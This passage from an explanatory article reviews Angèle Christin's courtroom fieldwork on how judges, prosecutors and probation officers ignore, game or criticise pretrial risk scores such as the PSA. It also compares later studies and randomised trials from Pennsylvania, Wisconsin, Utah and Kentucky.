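# Angèle Christin's fieldwork on how judges and court staff use risk assessment tools

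## What did Christin study, and how?

Angèle Christin is a sociologist at Stanford University who studies how people work with algorithms. In 2015 she began research in criminal courts, most of them American, to see what judges, prosecutors and court staff do with risk scores. A risk score is a number or category, such as low, medium or high, that estimates how likely a defendant is to miss court or be arrested again. Many of the judges and prosecutors she studied made little use of the scores.

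The scoring method is called a risk assessment tool. In *Data & Civil Rights*, a primer for a workshop on policing and justice, Christin, Rosenblat and boyd (2015) found such tools in four areas of American criminal justice: pretrial and bail decisions, sentencing, probation and parole, and juvenile justice. The decision differs by area. At a bail hearing, a judge decides whether a person who is still legally innocent goes home or waits in jail. A sentencing judge chooses a punishment, and a parole board decides whether to release a prisoner early. Two bail tools, one national and one from Virginia, show how the scores are produced.

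### From past cases to the judge

The national tool is the Public Safety Assessment, or PSA. It was developed by Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy founded by the billionaire John Arnold and his wife Laura, which provides it for free. Utah Courts' *Criminal Justice Data Used to Develop the Public Safety Assessment* describes how researchers built it. They pooled nine datasets with 1,515,051 cases and kept the 746,525 in which the defendant was free for some time before trial, since someone jailed the whole time cannot miss court or be arrested again. They started with 960 possible risk factors, ran a meta-analysis, then tested factors singly and in combination, and ended up with nine. When one of the nine was present, missed court dates and new arrests were at least 5 percent more frequent, and new violent arrests were nearly twice as frequent.

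A weakness of this procedure is that the researchers could learn only from people whom judges had released, and judges do not release people at random. The researchers could only guess how the others would have behaved. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, and a larger dataset does not solve it.

The tool produces three estimates, each from its own subset of the nine factors, as Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works* sets out. (The organisation helps jurisdictions adopt the PSA, with support from Arnold Ventures.)

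- For failure to appear in court, the factors are a pending charge at the time of arrest, any prior conviction, a missed court date in the past two years, and an older missed court date.
- For a new arrest, they are age, a pending charge, prior misdemeanor, felony and violent convictions, a missed court date in the past two years, and a prior sentence to incarceration.
- For a new violent arrest, they are a violent current offence, the combination of such an offence with an age of 20 or under, a pending charge, any prior conviction, and a prior violent conviction.

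Each factor carries points in proportion to how strongly it was associated with that outcome in the data. The totals for the first two outcomes are converted to scales from 1 to 6, where a lower number means lower risk. The total for violence is converted to a flag that is either present or absent. Whether the current charge is violent affects only the flag. A court date missed five years ago counts towards the risk of missing another one, but not towards the risk of a new arrest.

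A score is the rate at which past defendants with similar records got into trouble, applied to the person now in front of the judge.

After an arrest, a pretrial officer, who works for the court or an agency, gathers the data and calculates the score for the judge. According to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Responsible Use of the Public Safety Assessment* (2022), the PSA is meant only for adults who have been arrested and booked into jail and whose cases are still open, and the officer may use only the nine factors, with fixed data and definitions. Each jurisdiction draws up its own table, the Release Conditions Matrix, which matches scores to recommended conditions of release. Two counties using the same tool can therefore attach different recommendations to the same score, and the statistics can't be used to determine which is right.

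The score and recommendation then go to the judge, usually at the first court appearance, where the judge also hears from the prosecutor and the defence. According to Fresno County's *Using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)*, a document for the public, the judge weighs all of this along with the person's circumstances. The judge may override the recommendation.

Virginia's tool dates from 2003, has eight items, requires an interview with the defendant and takes about 20 minutes, according to the Bureau of Justice Assistance's profile, *Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument (VPRAI)*. The inputs that Christin and her co-authors listed for it in 2015 match an older edition of the manual, which survives as the *VPRAI Instruction Manual* (2021) of Siskiyou County, California. Besides charges and criminal history, that edition covers the defendant's residence, employment and history of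 drug abuse, and whether the defendant is a primary caregiver. The PSA's nine factors include none of these last four.

The contrast has since narrowed. The Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument (VPRAI) Instruction Manual* (2021) no longer lists residence or caregiving among the inputs, but it keeps employment and drug abuse. R Street Institute's *Virginia's Criminal Justice Crossroads* reports that the tool still requires an interview and an investigation, which leaves room for human judgement. An officer can check the record for a prior felony conviction, but a finding of past drug abuse depends partly on what the defendant admits and how the officer interprets the answer.

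### Promises and early warnings

Christin told Stanford News, in *Stanford scholar analyzes responses to algorithms in journalism, criminal justice*, that courts often adopted risk assessment tools because of growing awareness of racial bias at every step of the process, and that supporters hoped to relieve crowded jails by identifying low-risk defendants whom a judge could safely release. California Courts material describes the PSA's information as "race- and gender-neutral" and promises more safety, lower costs to taxpayers, and a fairer and more efficient system. Fresno County also promises consistency and transparency, and points to jurisdictions that released more people and relied less on money bail. *Technologies of Crime Prediction* (Brayne and Christin, 2021), a joint article with the sociologist Sarah Brayne, found that people in both police chiefs' offices and courthouses described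 algorithms as more objective and efficient than human discretion.

Some of these promises are weaker than they sound. Fresno County credits higher release rates to the PSA "when used with other pretrial improvements", so it is unclear how much the tool did by itself. Neutrality here means that race and gender are not inputs, but convictions and pending charges are, and these reflect what police and prosecutors did as well as what defendants did. The best-known test of whether such tools are neutral concerns a different one, the commercial product COMPAS. Christin (2020) recounts in *The ethnographer and the algorithm* that ProPublica reporters analysed more than 10,000 defendants' files from Broward County, Florida, and concluded in 2016 that COMPAS discriminated against African Americans. Academics then used the same data to propose other measures of fairness. A tool that needs only records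 may well save time, but if a tool requires a 20-minute interview with every defendant, someone has to conduct it.

In the 2015 primer, Christin and her co-authors also warned about how risk scores might affect judges. They drew these warnings from earlier literature, so the warnings are predictions, not evidence of what happened in any courtroom.

They expected judges to find scores hard to override, whatever the rules allowed, and expected the overrides that did occur to lean towards detention. The incentives make this plausible. If a judge releases a man with a high score and he hurts someone the next week, the score is on file and everyone can see that the judge went against it. If the judge jails a man with a low score, nobody will ever find out whether he would have turned up to every hearing. A cautious judge therefore has reason to depart from the tool only to detain someone. If judges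 do behave this way, a tool that advocates introduced to empty the jails would lead to fewer releases than the scores alone imply.

Another warning was about anchoring, people's tendency to keep their own estimates close to a number they have just seen. A judge may sincerely regard the score as one consideration among many and still start from it.

The last worry was about the purpose of punishment. Courts punish because the offender deserves it, to deter, to reform, or to incapacitate, which means keeping someone locked up so that they cannot offend in the meantime. A prediction of rearrest is most relevant to incapacitation and does not measure what a person deserves. The more weight a court gives the score, the less weight the other aims receive. This worry has much more force at sentencing than at bail, where judges already ordinarily consider how likely a defendant is to miss court or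 commit a new crime, as *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) notes.

All of these warnings depend on judges paying attention to the score, and someone has to be in the courthouse to find out whether they do.

### The fieldwork

Before she studied risk assessment tools, Christin did a year of fieldwork in a criminal court on the outskirts of Paris as a master's student in France. She studied how judges and prosecutors made decisions about defendants and what part racial bias played. According to Stanford STS's *Faculty Spotlight*, her first book, *Comparutions immédiates* (2008), grew out of this fieldwork. She then did a doctorate at Princeton and turned to studying journalism.

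Christin's earlier research on newsrooms shaped her study of courts. Between 2011 and 2015 she observed five newsrooms, three in Paris and two in New York, according to Stanford News. Editors there had installed programs such as Chartbeat, which count an article's visitors in real time and measure how long they stay. Christin watched what writers did with the numbers. From 2015 she gathered material on four criminal courts, three in the United States and one in France. Across the two fields she interviewed reporters, editors, judges, defence lawyers, probation officers and others.

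Christin compared web journalism and criminal justice, two very different fields. In both, professionals have their own standards of good work, and managers bring in software that is supposed to measure something the professionals used to judge for themselves. If journalists and judges react alike despite their different work, the explanation probably lies more in that shared situation than in the particular software. Christin did find similarities, above all a gap between what organisations said about their algorithms and how staff worked.

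Her publications on courts do not all rest on the same evidence, and people who cite them often run them together:

- The 2015 primer reviews existing literature.
- *Algorithms in Practice*, her 2017 article in the journal *Big Data & Society*, draws on the four courts and five newsrooms. When it appeared she had about two years of court research behind it, against four in newsrooms.
- The 2021 article with Brayne, which first came out online in 2020, reports on one midsized criminal court and one large urban police department.
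- *The ethnographer and the algorithm* is an essay on method that uses the comparison with Brayne as an example.

So the later and more developed argument about courts comes from a single courthouse. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes Christin's part as a study of prosecutors and judges using a pretrial tool, and Brayne's as a study of Los Angeles police officers. But in the 2020 essay, Christin writes that judges and prosecutors typically rely on several risk assessment tools, so it is risky to treat her findings as an evaluation of any one product, such as the PSA.

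### What ethnography can show

Ethnographers watch people at work and talk with them for long enough to learn how they see what they do. In the 2020 essay, Christin compares ethnography with two other ways of studying algorithms. Auditors run statistical tests on a system's output, as ProPublica did. Critics place algorithms in a longer history of racism, surveillance or markets. Neither approach shows much about what happens when a particular office receives a score, which ethnographers are better placed to study.

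Her argument is partly a reply to the complaint that algorithms are black boxes. Companies keep code secret, most people could not read it anyway, and some systems are too large or change too much for even their makers to follow. An ethnographer can avoid this problem by studying what people do with the output. Christin borrows the term "refraction" from physics to describe what happens to a tool in use. Just as light bends when it passes into water, a tool changes when it enters an organisation with its own habits and conflicts, and those changes reveal something about the organisation.

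In Christin's account, police software works as a dragnet, collecting and storing data on possible crimes and suspects, and tracking the officers too. Court tools work as triage, sorting defendants into risk categories and matching them with the available jail places and programmes. Police departments are also strongly hierarchical, whereas courts are fragmented, especially where voters elect the judges, and nobody can order an elected judge to follow a score. Christin and Brayne accordingly found that police departments implemented their algorithms more strictly than courts did. They also found a difference in attitude that analysing the code would not have revealed. Legal professionals often thought of their tools as mysterious, while officers did not see theirs as particularly opaque.

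Christin acknowledges several limits of ethnography. She writes that ethnographers "can only study places and practices to which they have access". A court that lets a sociologist in may differ from one that refuses. Two researchers of different age, race or gender would get different access to the same courthouse and collect different data. She recommends that researchers examine and state their own position, which helps readers account for its effect on the data but does not remove it.

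Ethnography cannot establish how common a practice is, partly because it covers few sites and partly because of how ethnographers choose whom to talk to. Christin describes a process in which the researcher settles on an angle, seeks out the people and cases that differ most on it, and stops when the same scenes and remarks keep coming back. This works well for finding the range of things judges do with scores, but poorly for estimating percentages, because the researcher deliberately seeks out unusual cases. Christin reports that many judges and prosecutors did not use the tools, and the design does not allow a more precise estimate.

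Christin's fieldwork also cannot measure how a score affects outcomes. A judge may say that she ignores the score, and an observer may see her leave the form unread, but she might have glanced at it earlier and shifted her decision towards the score without noticing, as the anchoring warning describes. Detecting that requires comparing decisions made with and without the score. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* reports on a randomised experiment on the effect of providing the PSA to judges at first appearance hearings. Chance decides which cases come with a score, so a systematic difference in the decisions can be attributed to the score. However, the trial can show that judges barely changed their decisions without showing why.

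### How far the tools have spread

Christin began her court research when risk assessment tools were much rarer. According to the 2015 primer, the PSA launched that year and was used in 21 jurisdictions. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research says the tool was created in 2013, so the later date probably refers to its wider release. Good Morning America later reported that more than 50 jurisdictions used it, the highest figure for the PSA alone.

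Broader counts are larger and less precise. The Appeal, a news site on criminal justice, reports that nearly every state and the federal system use risk assessment in some form. In the most recent total, Robson (2024) puts the number of American jurisdictions with some kind of predictive technology above 3,000. That figure includes software that directs police patrols as well as tools for detention and parole, so it can't be compared with the 21 from 2015 to calculate a growth rate. A jurisdiction can also be a small county or a whole state, so none of these numbers can be converted into a share of defendants. The counts also include every place that has adopted a tool, whether or not the judges there look at the scores.

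## How did judges, prosecutors and probation officers respond to the scores?

Many of the judges and prosecutors Christin studied did not use the scores, and probation officers sometimes changed the data they entered to get the score they wanted. In *Algorithms in practice* (2017), she calls the gap between a tool's intended and actual effects "decoupling". Sociologists use the word for organisations whose staff don't work the way the organisation says they do.

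Christin wrote, in a passage that Stanford News quotes, that managers in courts and newsrooms often stress how "data-driven", modern and rational their organisation is. A court can keep up that description without much effort and without anyone lying. It adopts a tool, trains officers to fill it in and puts a score in each file, and the judge then decides much as before. Nobody has a strong reason to make practice match the description, because the managers can point to a reform and the judges remain free to decide cases by their own judgement.

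Christin uses the term "buffering strategies" for the ways staff limit a tool's effect on their daily work. In her 2017 article, she identifies foot-dragging, gaming and open critique. Brayne and Christin later identified foot-dragging and data obfuscation as the practical strategies of resistance in the police department and court they studied.

Scholars link Christin's court findings to different tools. Mölders (2021), in *Legal Algorithms and Solutionism*, presents them as evidence about the PSA, while Mulligan, Kroll and colleagues (2019), in *This Thing Called Fairness*, discuss them in a case study of COMPAS. Judges and prosecutors typically rely on several tools, so the findings can't safely be attributed to either one alone.

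### Ignoring the score

Foot-dragging means ignoring or barely using a tool without openly refusing it. According to Mölders, some judges printed out the score sheets and placed them towards the end of case files that ran to a hundred pages or more. The court had still formally received the score, but a judge is unlikely to reach the last pages during a pretrial hearing, which lasts two to five minutes according to Esthappan (2024) in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*.

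A senior judge told Christin, in an interview that Mulligan and colleagues quote, "I don't look at the numbers. There are things you can't quantify." The judge added that the same case could end differently in two courts, or in the same court two weeks apart, and that this was justice. Supporters of risk assessment tools see that variation as the problem, because they want people with similar records to be treated similarly whichever judge they face. The judge believed that a just decision depends on things no form records, so some variation is a sign that the court is paying attention. A more accurate score would not settle this disagreement about fairness. But if nothing about the defendant changes in two weeks, it is hard to see which unrecorded fact could justify jailing him at one hearing and releasing him at the other.

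There is less evidence on prosecutors. Stanford News lists them, along with judges, among the people who did not use the tools, and a former prosecutor told Christin that he did not "put much stock" in them. He may have given the scores little weight or never looked at them. If he did look, they could still have anchored his judgement.

These findings run against what Christin expected in 2015, which was that judges would find scores hard to override. Fear of blame keeps a judge close to the score only if somebody compares it with the decision. If the prosecutor doesn't mention the score and the sheet is at the back of the file, a judge can depart from it without anyone in the courtroom noticing. Judges could still be blamed if a defendant later committed a serious crime, but that risk was evidently not enough to make these judges consult the scores.

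Esthappan summarises the qualitative research, including Christin's, as showing that court staff held mixed opinions and that some used the scores more than others. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes Brayne and Christin's evidence as showing substantial resistance, but also cases in which organisations incorporated the tools.

### Adjusting the score

Probation officers often supplied the data, so they could resist in a different way, by gaming the tool. Mulligan and colleagues report that Christin found officers engaged in "criteria tinkering", changing the variables they entered until the tool produced the score they thought right for that defendant.

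If a probation officer believes that a young man with a chaotic record is doing better than his file suggests, the officer can lower his score on a tool that asks about employment by counting irregular work as a job. The judge sees only the lower score and cannot tell that it partly reflects the officer's opinion.

Gaming can be hard to distinguish from honest interpretation. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed pretrial workers across the United States, and many acknowledged doing things they understood would change a tool's inputs or outputs. One Virginia officer was supposed to count a defendant as employed at 20 hours of work a week. He said he didn't care whether the person paid taxes on the income, because he thought the question was meant to establish whether work structured the person's time. That is arguably a sensible reading of a vague rule, but another officer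 might enter the same answer only to lower the score, and the completed form would look identical. Riley's interviews support Christin's finding by showing a similar practice elsewhere, but they don't show how often officers start from the score they want.

The practice is also older than Christin's fieldwork. Esthappan traces it to a 2009 study by Hannah-Moffat, Maurutto and Turnbull as well as to Brayne and Christin.

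Gaming is a little hard to reconcile with the finding that judges ignored the scores, because an officer has no reason to adjust a number that nobody will read. Officers who did so presumably thought the score mattered to someone, perhaps to a judge who did look at it or to a supervisor who checked whether the officer's decisions matched it. Or an officer who must complete the form may want it to agree with a judgement already made.

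Data obfuscation is a broader term, which Pruss (2023), in *Ghosting the Machine*, explains as manipulating a system's data to make the system useless. The clearest example is in research Riley cites on police officers who interfered with the antennae on their patrol cars so that managers could not hear their conversations. The officers wanted managers to have less information, rather than to produce a particular result. In court, the practice that later scholars describe is the probation officers' tinkering, so "gaming" in 2017 and "data obfuscation" in 2021 probably refer to much the same behaviour there. Counting them as two findings would overstate the evidence.

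### Criticising the tool

According to Mulligan and colleagues, some legal professionals openly contested the tools' data and methods, which they called "crude" and "problematic", and criticised the companies behind them. The former prosecutor said he would rather look at a defendant's actual behaviour. He did not know how the tests had been administered, in what circumstances or with what data. He said that with such tools "the output is only as good as the input", and he considered the input controversial.

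A court can answer some of these objections by explaining how an officer gathers the data, and a developer can answer others by publishing the factors, as the PSA's developer has done. Objections to COMPAS are harder to answer. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, note that its maker provides little documentation, although researchers who tried to reconstruct it found something close to a simple weighted sum. If the reconstruction is right, lawyers struggle to understand COMPAS mainly because the company keeps it secret, not because the mathematics is especially difficult.

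Published inputs are still controversial, because criminal records partly reflect police decisions. The objection that defendants should be judged on their actual behaviour is weaker against the PSA, which counts missed court dates, than against a tool that considers where a defendant lives.

Stanford News reports that many people working in criminal justice also questioned the tools' reliability because for-profit companies had made some of them. This doesn't fully explain the resistance to risk scores, because the PSA isn't a commercial product. More generally, legal professionals trusted their own judgement and saw no reason to follow an opaque model, so a cheaper or more transparent tool would not necessarily change their minds.

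These are also reasons that people gave to a sociologist. A prosecutor who never opened the score sheet because he was busy might still cite data quality when asked, because it sounds more respectable. Open critique is good evidence that legal professionals doubted the tools, but weaker evidence that the doubts came first and caused them to stop using the scores.

### Fears about skill and surveillance

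Brayne and Christin found that fears of deskilling and of closer surveillance by managers fuelled resentment in both the police department and the court. Deskilling means losing the skilled part of a job. A judge's standing depends on the ability to weigh a charge, a record and a person's circumstances. If an officer with a nine-item form can do the same, the judge's experience counts for less. According to Esthappan, judges in the Southern county courtroom Christin studied saw the scores as a form of oversight that deskilled them, and in effect ignored the scores.

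Staff have a practical reason to fear surveillance, because once a file contains both a recommendation and a decision, a supervisor can count how often each person departs from the tool. Pruss reports that Brayne and Christin found the strongest resistance where managers also used the technology to control staff and track their productivity. Researchers call it "function creep" when a tool introduced for one purpose gradually acquires another.

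This fear of managers should affect some people in a courthouse more than others. Probation officers have supervisors, and most prosecutors work under a chief prosecutor. Elected judges have no manager in the ordinary sense, though voters and reporters can still look at their records. If fear of managers were the main cause of resistance, judges should have resisted least, yet many of them didn't use the scores. Judges seem more likely to have resisted because the scores threatened their discretion.

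Pruss's later interviews in Pennsylvania suggest the same. Judges there overwhelmingly ignored the tool, even though nobody was using it to monitor them. Pruss did find some fear of deskilling, but concluded that fears of deskilling and surveillance were unlikely to explain all of the resistance.

### Newsrooms and police

Christin found similar behaviour among people with no legal training, so the law is unlikely to be the only cause. Lawyers learn to treat each case on its own facts, and a statistical score is about groups. But some newspaper staff writers also did not use the programs that counted their readers, and some avoided them on principle. One told her that the figures were stressful and described trying not to get too wrapped up in them. Riley cites research on police officers who ignored software that recommended where to patrol.

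Legal training therefore can't be necessary for this kind of resistance, which supports Christin's view that the cause lies in professional work more generally.

The comparison doesn't rule out a simpler explanation: employees of all kinds may dislike software that lets managers measure them. To separate this from professional pride, a researcher would need to study closely monitored workers whose jobs, unlike those of reporters, judges and police officers, involve little expert judgement. If those workers dragged their feet in the same way, professional pride would explain less.

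Older research suggests that prediction itself may not be the main problem either. Mölders describes computer systems, some from the 1990s and earlier, that gave judges information about current sentencing practice but did not score defendants. Canadian judges still showed little interest in theirs and were not used to working with numbers. In British Columbia, the developers had not consulted judges enough, especially at the start. In New South Wales, Australia, the commission that ran the system also handled judicial education and made training part of the project from the beginning, and users reportedly received it well.

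### When professionals resist

Christin proposes three conditions that affect how strongly professionals resist an algorithm: how it is built, whether the profession monopolises its expertise, and whether a central authority promotes it. Courts and newsrooms differ on all three. A risk score can arrive once, on a sheet of paper, whereas Chartbeat, a web analytics program, updates while reporters work. Only judges can decide cases, but anyone can publish an article. An editor can install a program on every employee's computer, while elected judges have no boss who could do that. Because all three conditions differ at once, comparing the two fields can't show which matters most.

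Studying only courts helps little with the first condition. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, most risk assessment tools in use rely on older statistical methods, and the only real-world example of advanced machine learning they could find was at Pennsylvania's parole board. The tools differ in how secret they are and which questions they include, but researchers would have to compare similar judges using different tools to find out whether those differences affect resistance.

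Judges have the legal power to decide and can leave a score unread. Probation officers whose job includes producing the score can't easily do that, but they can change what goes into it. Professional power may therefore influence the form that resistance takes as well as its strength. The comparison is only suggestive, because judges and officers also differ in training, workload and access to the data.

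Christin's third condition, central authority, has the most evidence behind it. Police departments use algorithms more strictly than courts do, which fits this condition, but police software also does a different job, so hierarchy may not be the only reason. Kentucky is a closer test because the comparison is within one profession in one state over time. Esthappan reports that Stevenson's 2018 evaluation found that judges' use of risk assessment there rose sharply, then fell equally sharply as official support waned. This is what we would expect if central authority matters, although judges might also have lost interest as the novelty wore off. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi still list how judges' responses vary between individuals and settings as a substantial gap in the research.

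## Do judges in other courts also ignore risk scores?

Judges in Pennsylvania almost completely ignored a sentencing tool. Bail judges elsewhere have used risk scores selectively. Researchers found that a score or recommendation changed some decisions in Kentucky, Wisconsin and Utah, but the largest change, in Kentucky, did not last.

### Pennsylvania's sentencing tool

The closest match to Christin's finding comes from Pruss, who interviewed 23 people in Pennsylvania's criminal justice system, including 15 judges from five counties. In July 2020 the state introduced a risk assessment tool for sentencing, which estimates whether a person will be convicted again within three years of leaving prison. The tool adds up points for age, gender, prior convictions and other factors to give a score from 0 to 18, which the judge never sees. If the score is low or high, a box on the sentencing form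 shows "Additional Information", to suggest that the judge order a pre-sentence report on the person's background. Otherwise the box shows "NA".

Only two of the 15 judges regularly consulted the box, and neither could remember it affecting a decision to order a report. Several others called the tool useless. One didn't believe that the county had such a tool and phoned a supervising judge during the interview. Pruss had approached 86 judges, and those who agreed to talk probably knew more about risk assessment than most, so actual use may be even lower. The Pennsylvania Sentencing Commission, which developed the tool, also found in its own data that judges had not changed how often they ordered reports.

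Pruss attributes this mainly to how the courts and the Commission worked. Judges had settled habits about pre-sentence reports, and some ordered one for every trial case while others almost never did. In Philadelphia and Allegheny counties, the reports contained information that a judge could get by talking to the defendant. After years of public objections, the Commission had also removed the most controversial parts of the tool, including the display of the score itself. Some judges told Pruss they would have preferred to see a risk category. The training campaign coincided with the start of the pandemic, and nearly all the judges misunderstood something about the tool.

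These results support Christin's observation that judges ignore risk scores better than they support her explanation, which is that the judges she studied saw the scores as a threat to their discretion. Slightly more than half of the judges Pruss interviewed supported risk assessment at some stage of the process. One self-described "cheerleader" for such tools simply preferred the more detailed one used in their own county.

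### Selective use at bail hearings

Between July 2022 and July 2023, Esthappan interviewed 27 judges, 44 percent of those handling pretrial hearings in four large urban courts in the Northwest, Midwest, South and West. Esthappan also watched 50 hours of hearings in the Midwestern court. Many judges welcomed the scores in some cases and dismissed them in others, contrary to the initial assumption that they would do one or the other.

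One reason judges used scores was that they were short of time. A judge whom Esthappan calls Brown described running into court unprepared, opening the file and going straight to the score. Another judge found the scores most useful when they were very high or very low, and not much help in between.

The charge often mattered more than the score. Judge Garcia dismissed a high score for a 62-year-old accused of possessing 0.1 gram of crack, because the score came from a long criminal history. Months later, Esthappan watched a public defender argue before Garcia for release on the basis of a low score. The defendant faced a felony battery charge involving a high-capacity magazine, and Garcia interrupted to order detention.

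Judges also used scores to protect themselves from criticism. Judge Hall admitted that he sometimes cited the score to justify a decision that a victim opposed. When a score was politically inconvenient, judges would begin with "despite" the score and then give their own view of the case. A judge who cites a score this way may have made up their mind before looking at it. The score then affects only how the judge explains the decision, and it is hard to tell from interviews when this has happened.

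Court records offer some support for the idea that criticism affects whether judges follow risk assessments. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* found that judges facing competitive partisan elections became much more likely, just before the vote, to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards.

### Agreement without influence

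Esthappan cites a 2019 national survey by DeMichele and colleagues in which 63 percent of judges always or often agreed with pretrial risk scores, and 79 percent always or often made decisions consistent with the recommendations. These figures don't prove that the tools influenced the judges, so they may not contradict Christin's findings as much as they appear to. For example, a judge who releases a first-time shoplifter with a low score would probably have released her without the score.

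A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, shows how much judges' decisions can agree with a risk score they haven't seen. Kosuke Imai and colleagues ran the trial, the first field trial of how a risk assessment tool affects judges, and assigned cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* explains that court employees calculated a PSA score for every case but gave the judge the printout only when the case number ended in an even digit.

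Without the printout, decisions matched the recommendation in 70 percent of cases, according to the counts in Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* With it, they matched in 75.5 percent. A judge there could truthfully report agreeing with the tool three times out of four, even though the printout accounted for less than 6 percentage points of that agreement. (The 79 percent in the survey is a share of judges, not of decisions, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.)

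### Two randomised trials

In the first Dane County results, from 1,891 cases, judges with the PSA printout set cash bail less often when the recommendation was release, and more often when it was cash bail. These shifts cancelled out, so the PSA seemed to have little effect on decisions overall. Judges released 705 defendants without cash bail in each group, out of 948 with the printout and 943 without it.

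The final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), confirmed modest changes. For example, among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for risk of a new arrest, 58 percent avoided cash bail without the PSA, compared with 45 percent with it. Yet the tool had no statistically significant effect on new crime, missed court dates, days in jail or racial disparities. The researchers' best guess is that the PSA did not separate high-risk from low-risk defendants well in Dane County, and that bail itself deterred few people. They estimate that only about 5 percent of defendants would misbehave if released without cash bail but not if they had to pay.

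The scores also did not make bail decisions more accurate. In the published analysis of the interim data, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) found that judges made the wrong choice about as often with the PSA as without it. They counted a choice as wrong if the judge demanded cash from someone who would have stayed out of trouble or released someone who did not. Following the PSA's recommendations automatically would have led to more unnecessary cash bail.

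A second trial, in four Utah counties, is larger and shows a clearer effect on release. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyses 9,855 first arrests from this trial. Utah judges make the first bail decision online from written files, without hearing from the defendant or any lawyer. The table converts the counts from both trials into percentages.

| Recommendation and decision | Without the score | With the score |
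|---|---|---|
| Dane County: release recommended, judge released without cash bail | 85% | 89% |
| Dane County: cash bail recommended, judge set cash bail | 43% | 52% |
| Utah: release recommended, judge released without cash bail | 20% | 28% |
| Utah: release not recommended, judge set cash bail | 85% | 84% |

Utah judges' decisions moved towards the tool's recommendations only when it recommended release, and even then judges overrode it about seven times in ten. In Dane County, most overrides were more lenient than the recommendation. In 2015, Christin and her co-authors expected overrides to lean towards detention, which is true of Utah but not of Dane County. The direction of overrides probably depends partly on how strict each jurisdiction makes its recommendations.

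Arnold Ventures partly funded this research, but the results are not favorable to its tool. A more serious concern is that the trials may understate the tool's influence, because judges who see the scores in half of their cases could learn which factors matter and apply them to the other half. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions* (2025) uses the Dane County trial to argue that an experiment's design can change how judges respond to scores.

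### Kentucky's recommendations

In both trials, judges received a score and a recommendation together, so we can't tell from the results which one mattered. Albright (2025) separated their effects in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* using a natural experiment, a policy change that happened to create a useful comparison.

In Kentucky, a pretrial officer phones the judge within 24 hours of the defendant's arrival in jail. In early 2011 the officer could already tell the judge whether the defendant was low, moderate or high risk. This category came from a score between 0 and 24, which the officer did not share with the judge. In June 2011 a new law recommended release without money bail for all low- and moderate-risk defendants. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and did not change how officers calculated the score. Judges could override the recommendation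 by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

Money bail can keep people in jail simply because they are poor. In *Who decides?*, McKay (2025) describes a man arrested in Fayette County in 2018 who could not pay $7,500 and spent 83 days in jail before trial.

About 90 percent of the cases in Albright's data were low or moderate risk. Before the law, however, judges granted release without money bail in only 32 percent of all cases. Albright first compared low- and moderate-risk cases with high-risk ones, before and after the law. Release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points from 31 percent in low- and moderate-risk cases, an increase of about 50 percent, with no similar rise in high-risk cases.

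Defendants with 13 points were moderate risk, just below the high-risk cutoff, and received the recommendation, while those with 14 were high risk and did not. After the law, judges were 12.7 percentage points more likely to release defendants with 13 points without money bail than those with 14. But the gap was already 6.5 percentage points before June 2011, because the two groups had different labels and defendants with 14 points were more likely to have a felony conviction. Subtracting this earlier gap leaves 6.2 percentage points attributable to the recommendation, an increase of about 40 percent over the 16 percent rate among defendants with 14 points.

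The law also required judges to consider the risk category, which had previously been optional. Albright estimated that judges had already used it in about 80 percent of cases and adjusted the result for the rest. The final estimate is 30 to 40 percent for marginal cases. An earlier draft, Albright (2024), put it at 50 percent, and McKay's article still gives that figure.

Albright argues that a recommendation can influence judges who already know the risk category because it protects them from blame. If a judge releases someone without bail and that person commits a crime, the judge can point out that the legislature recommended release without bail. In 2015 Christin and her co-authors had expected fear of blame to push judges towards detention, but with the recommendation in place, the same fear may have made Kentucky judges more lenient.

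A further test makes it unlikely that judges were simply learning something new about risk. Albright looked at people arrested for misdemeanours who had no points. Any judge could see that they were low risk, but their rate of release without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points from 66 percent. This does not prove the blame explanation, because judges may instead have felt obliged to respect the legislature's wishes, or found it easier to accept a default than to give a reason for departing from it.

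### Effects that faded

Albright's data end in June 2013, so they can't show whether the change lasted. The Intercept (2020) reports that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after Kentucky made risk assessment mandatory. Stevenson found that judges' early use of the tool did not last. According to a brief from the American Constitution Society (2018), reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration, although judges varied greatly in how closely they followed the recommendations.

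In the 2024 draft, Albright found that Kentucky's recommendations helped Black defendants less than white defendants with identical scores, mainly because judges who handled more Black defendants responded less to the recommendations.

Stevenson and Doleac studied a sentencing tool, introduced in Virginia in 2003, that recommended alternatives to prison for some offenders. It was separate from the state's bail tool. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, judges often overrode the sentencing tool's recommendations, and its influence declined over time. Judges' departures from the tool tended to be more lenient for defendants who were young, married or employed, while Black defendants received longer sentences than the recommendations implied.

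Judges who overrode the tool did not always defeat its purpose. Pruss notes that strict adherence would have lengthened young people's sentences, because the tool treated youth as a risk factor. Stevenson and Doleac estimated, however, that following it consistently would have shortened sentences and reduced incarceration overall, but slightly increased reoffending. That estimate assumes that people in prison would have reoffended as often as released people with the same score, which may not be true if judges had good reasons for imprisoning them.

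In their 2026 review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk assessment tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing, and they find no evidence that judges rely on them too much. They describe the Dane County trial as a null result, which is right about accuracy and what happened to defendants but overlooks the decisions that moved towards the recommendations. They also discuss Viljoen and colleagues' analysis of 22 observational studies, which found somewhat less incarceration where courts used the tools. More than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias.

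### Do the findings conflict?

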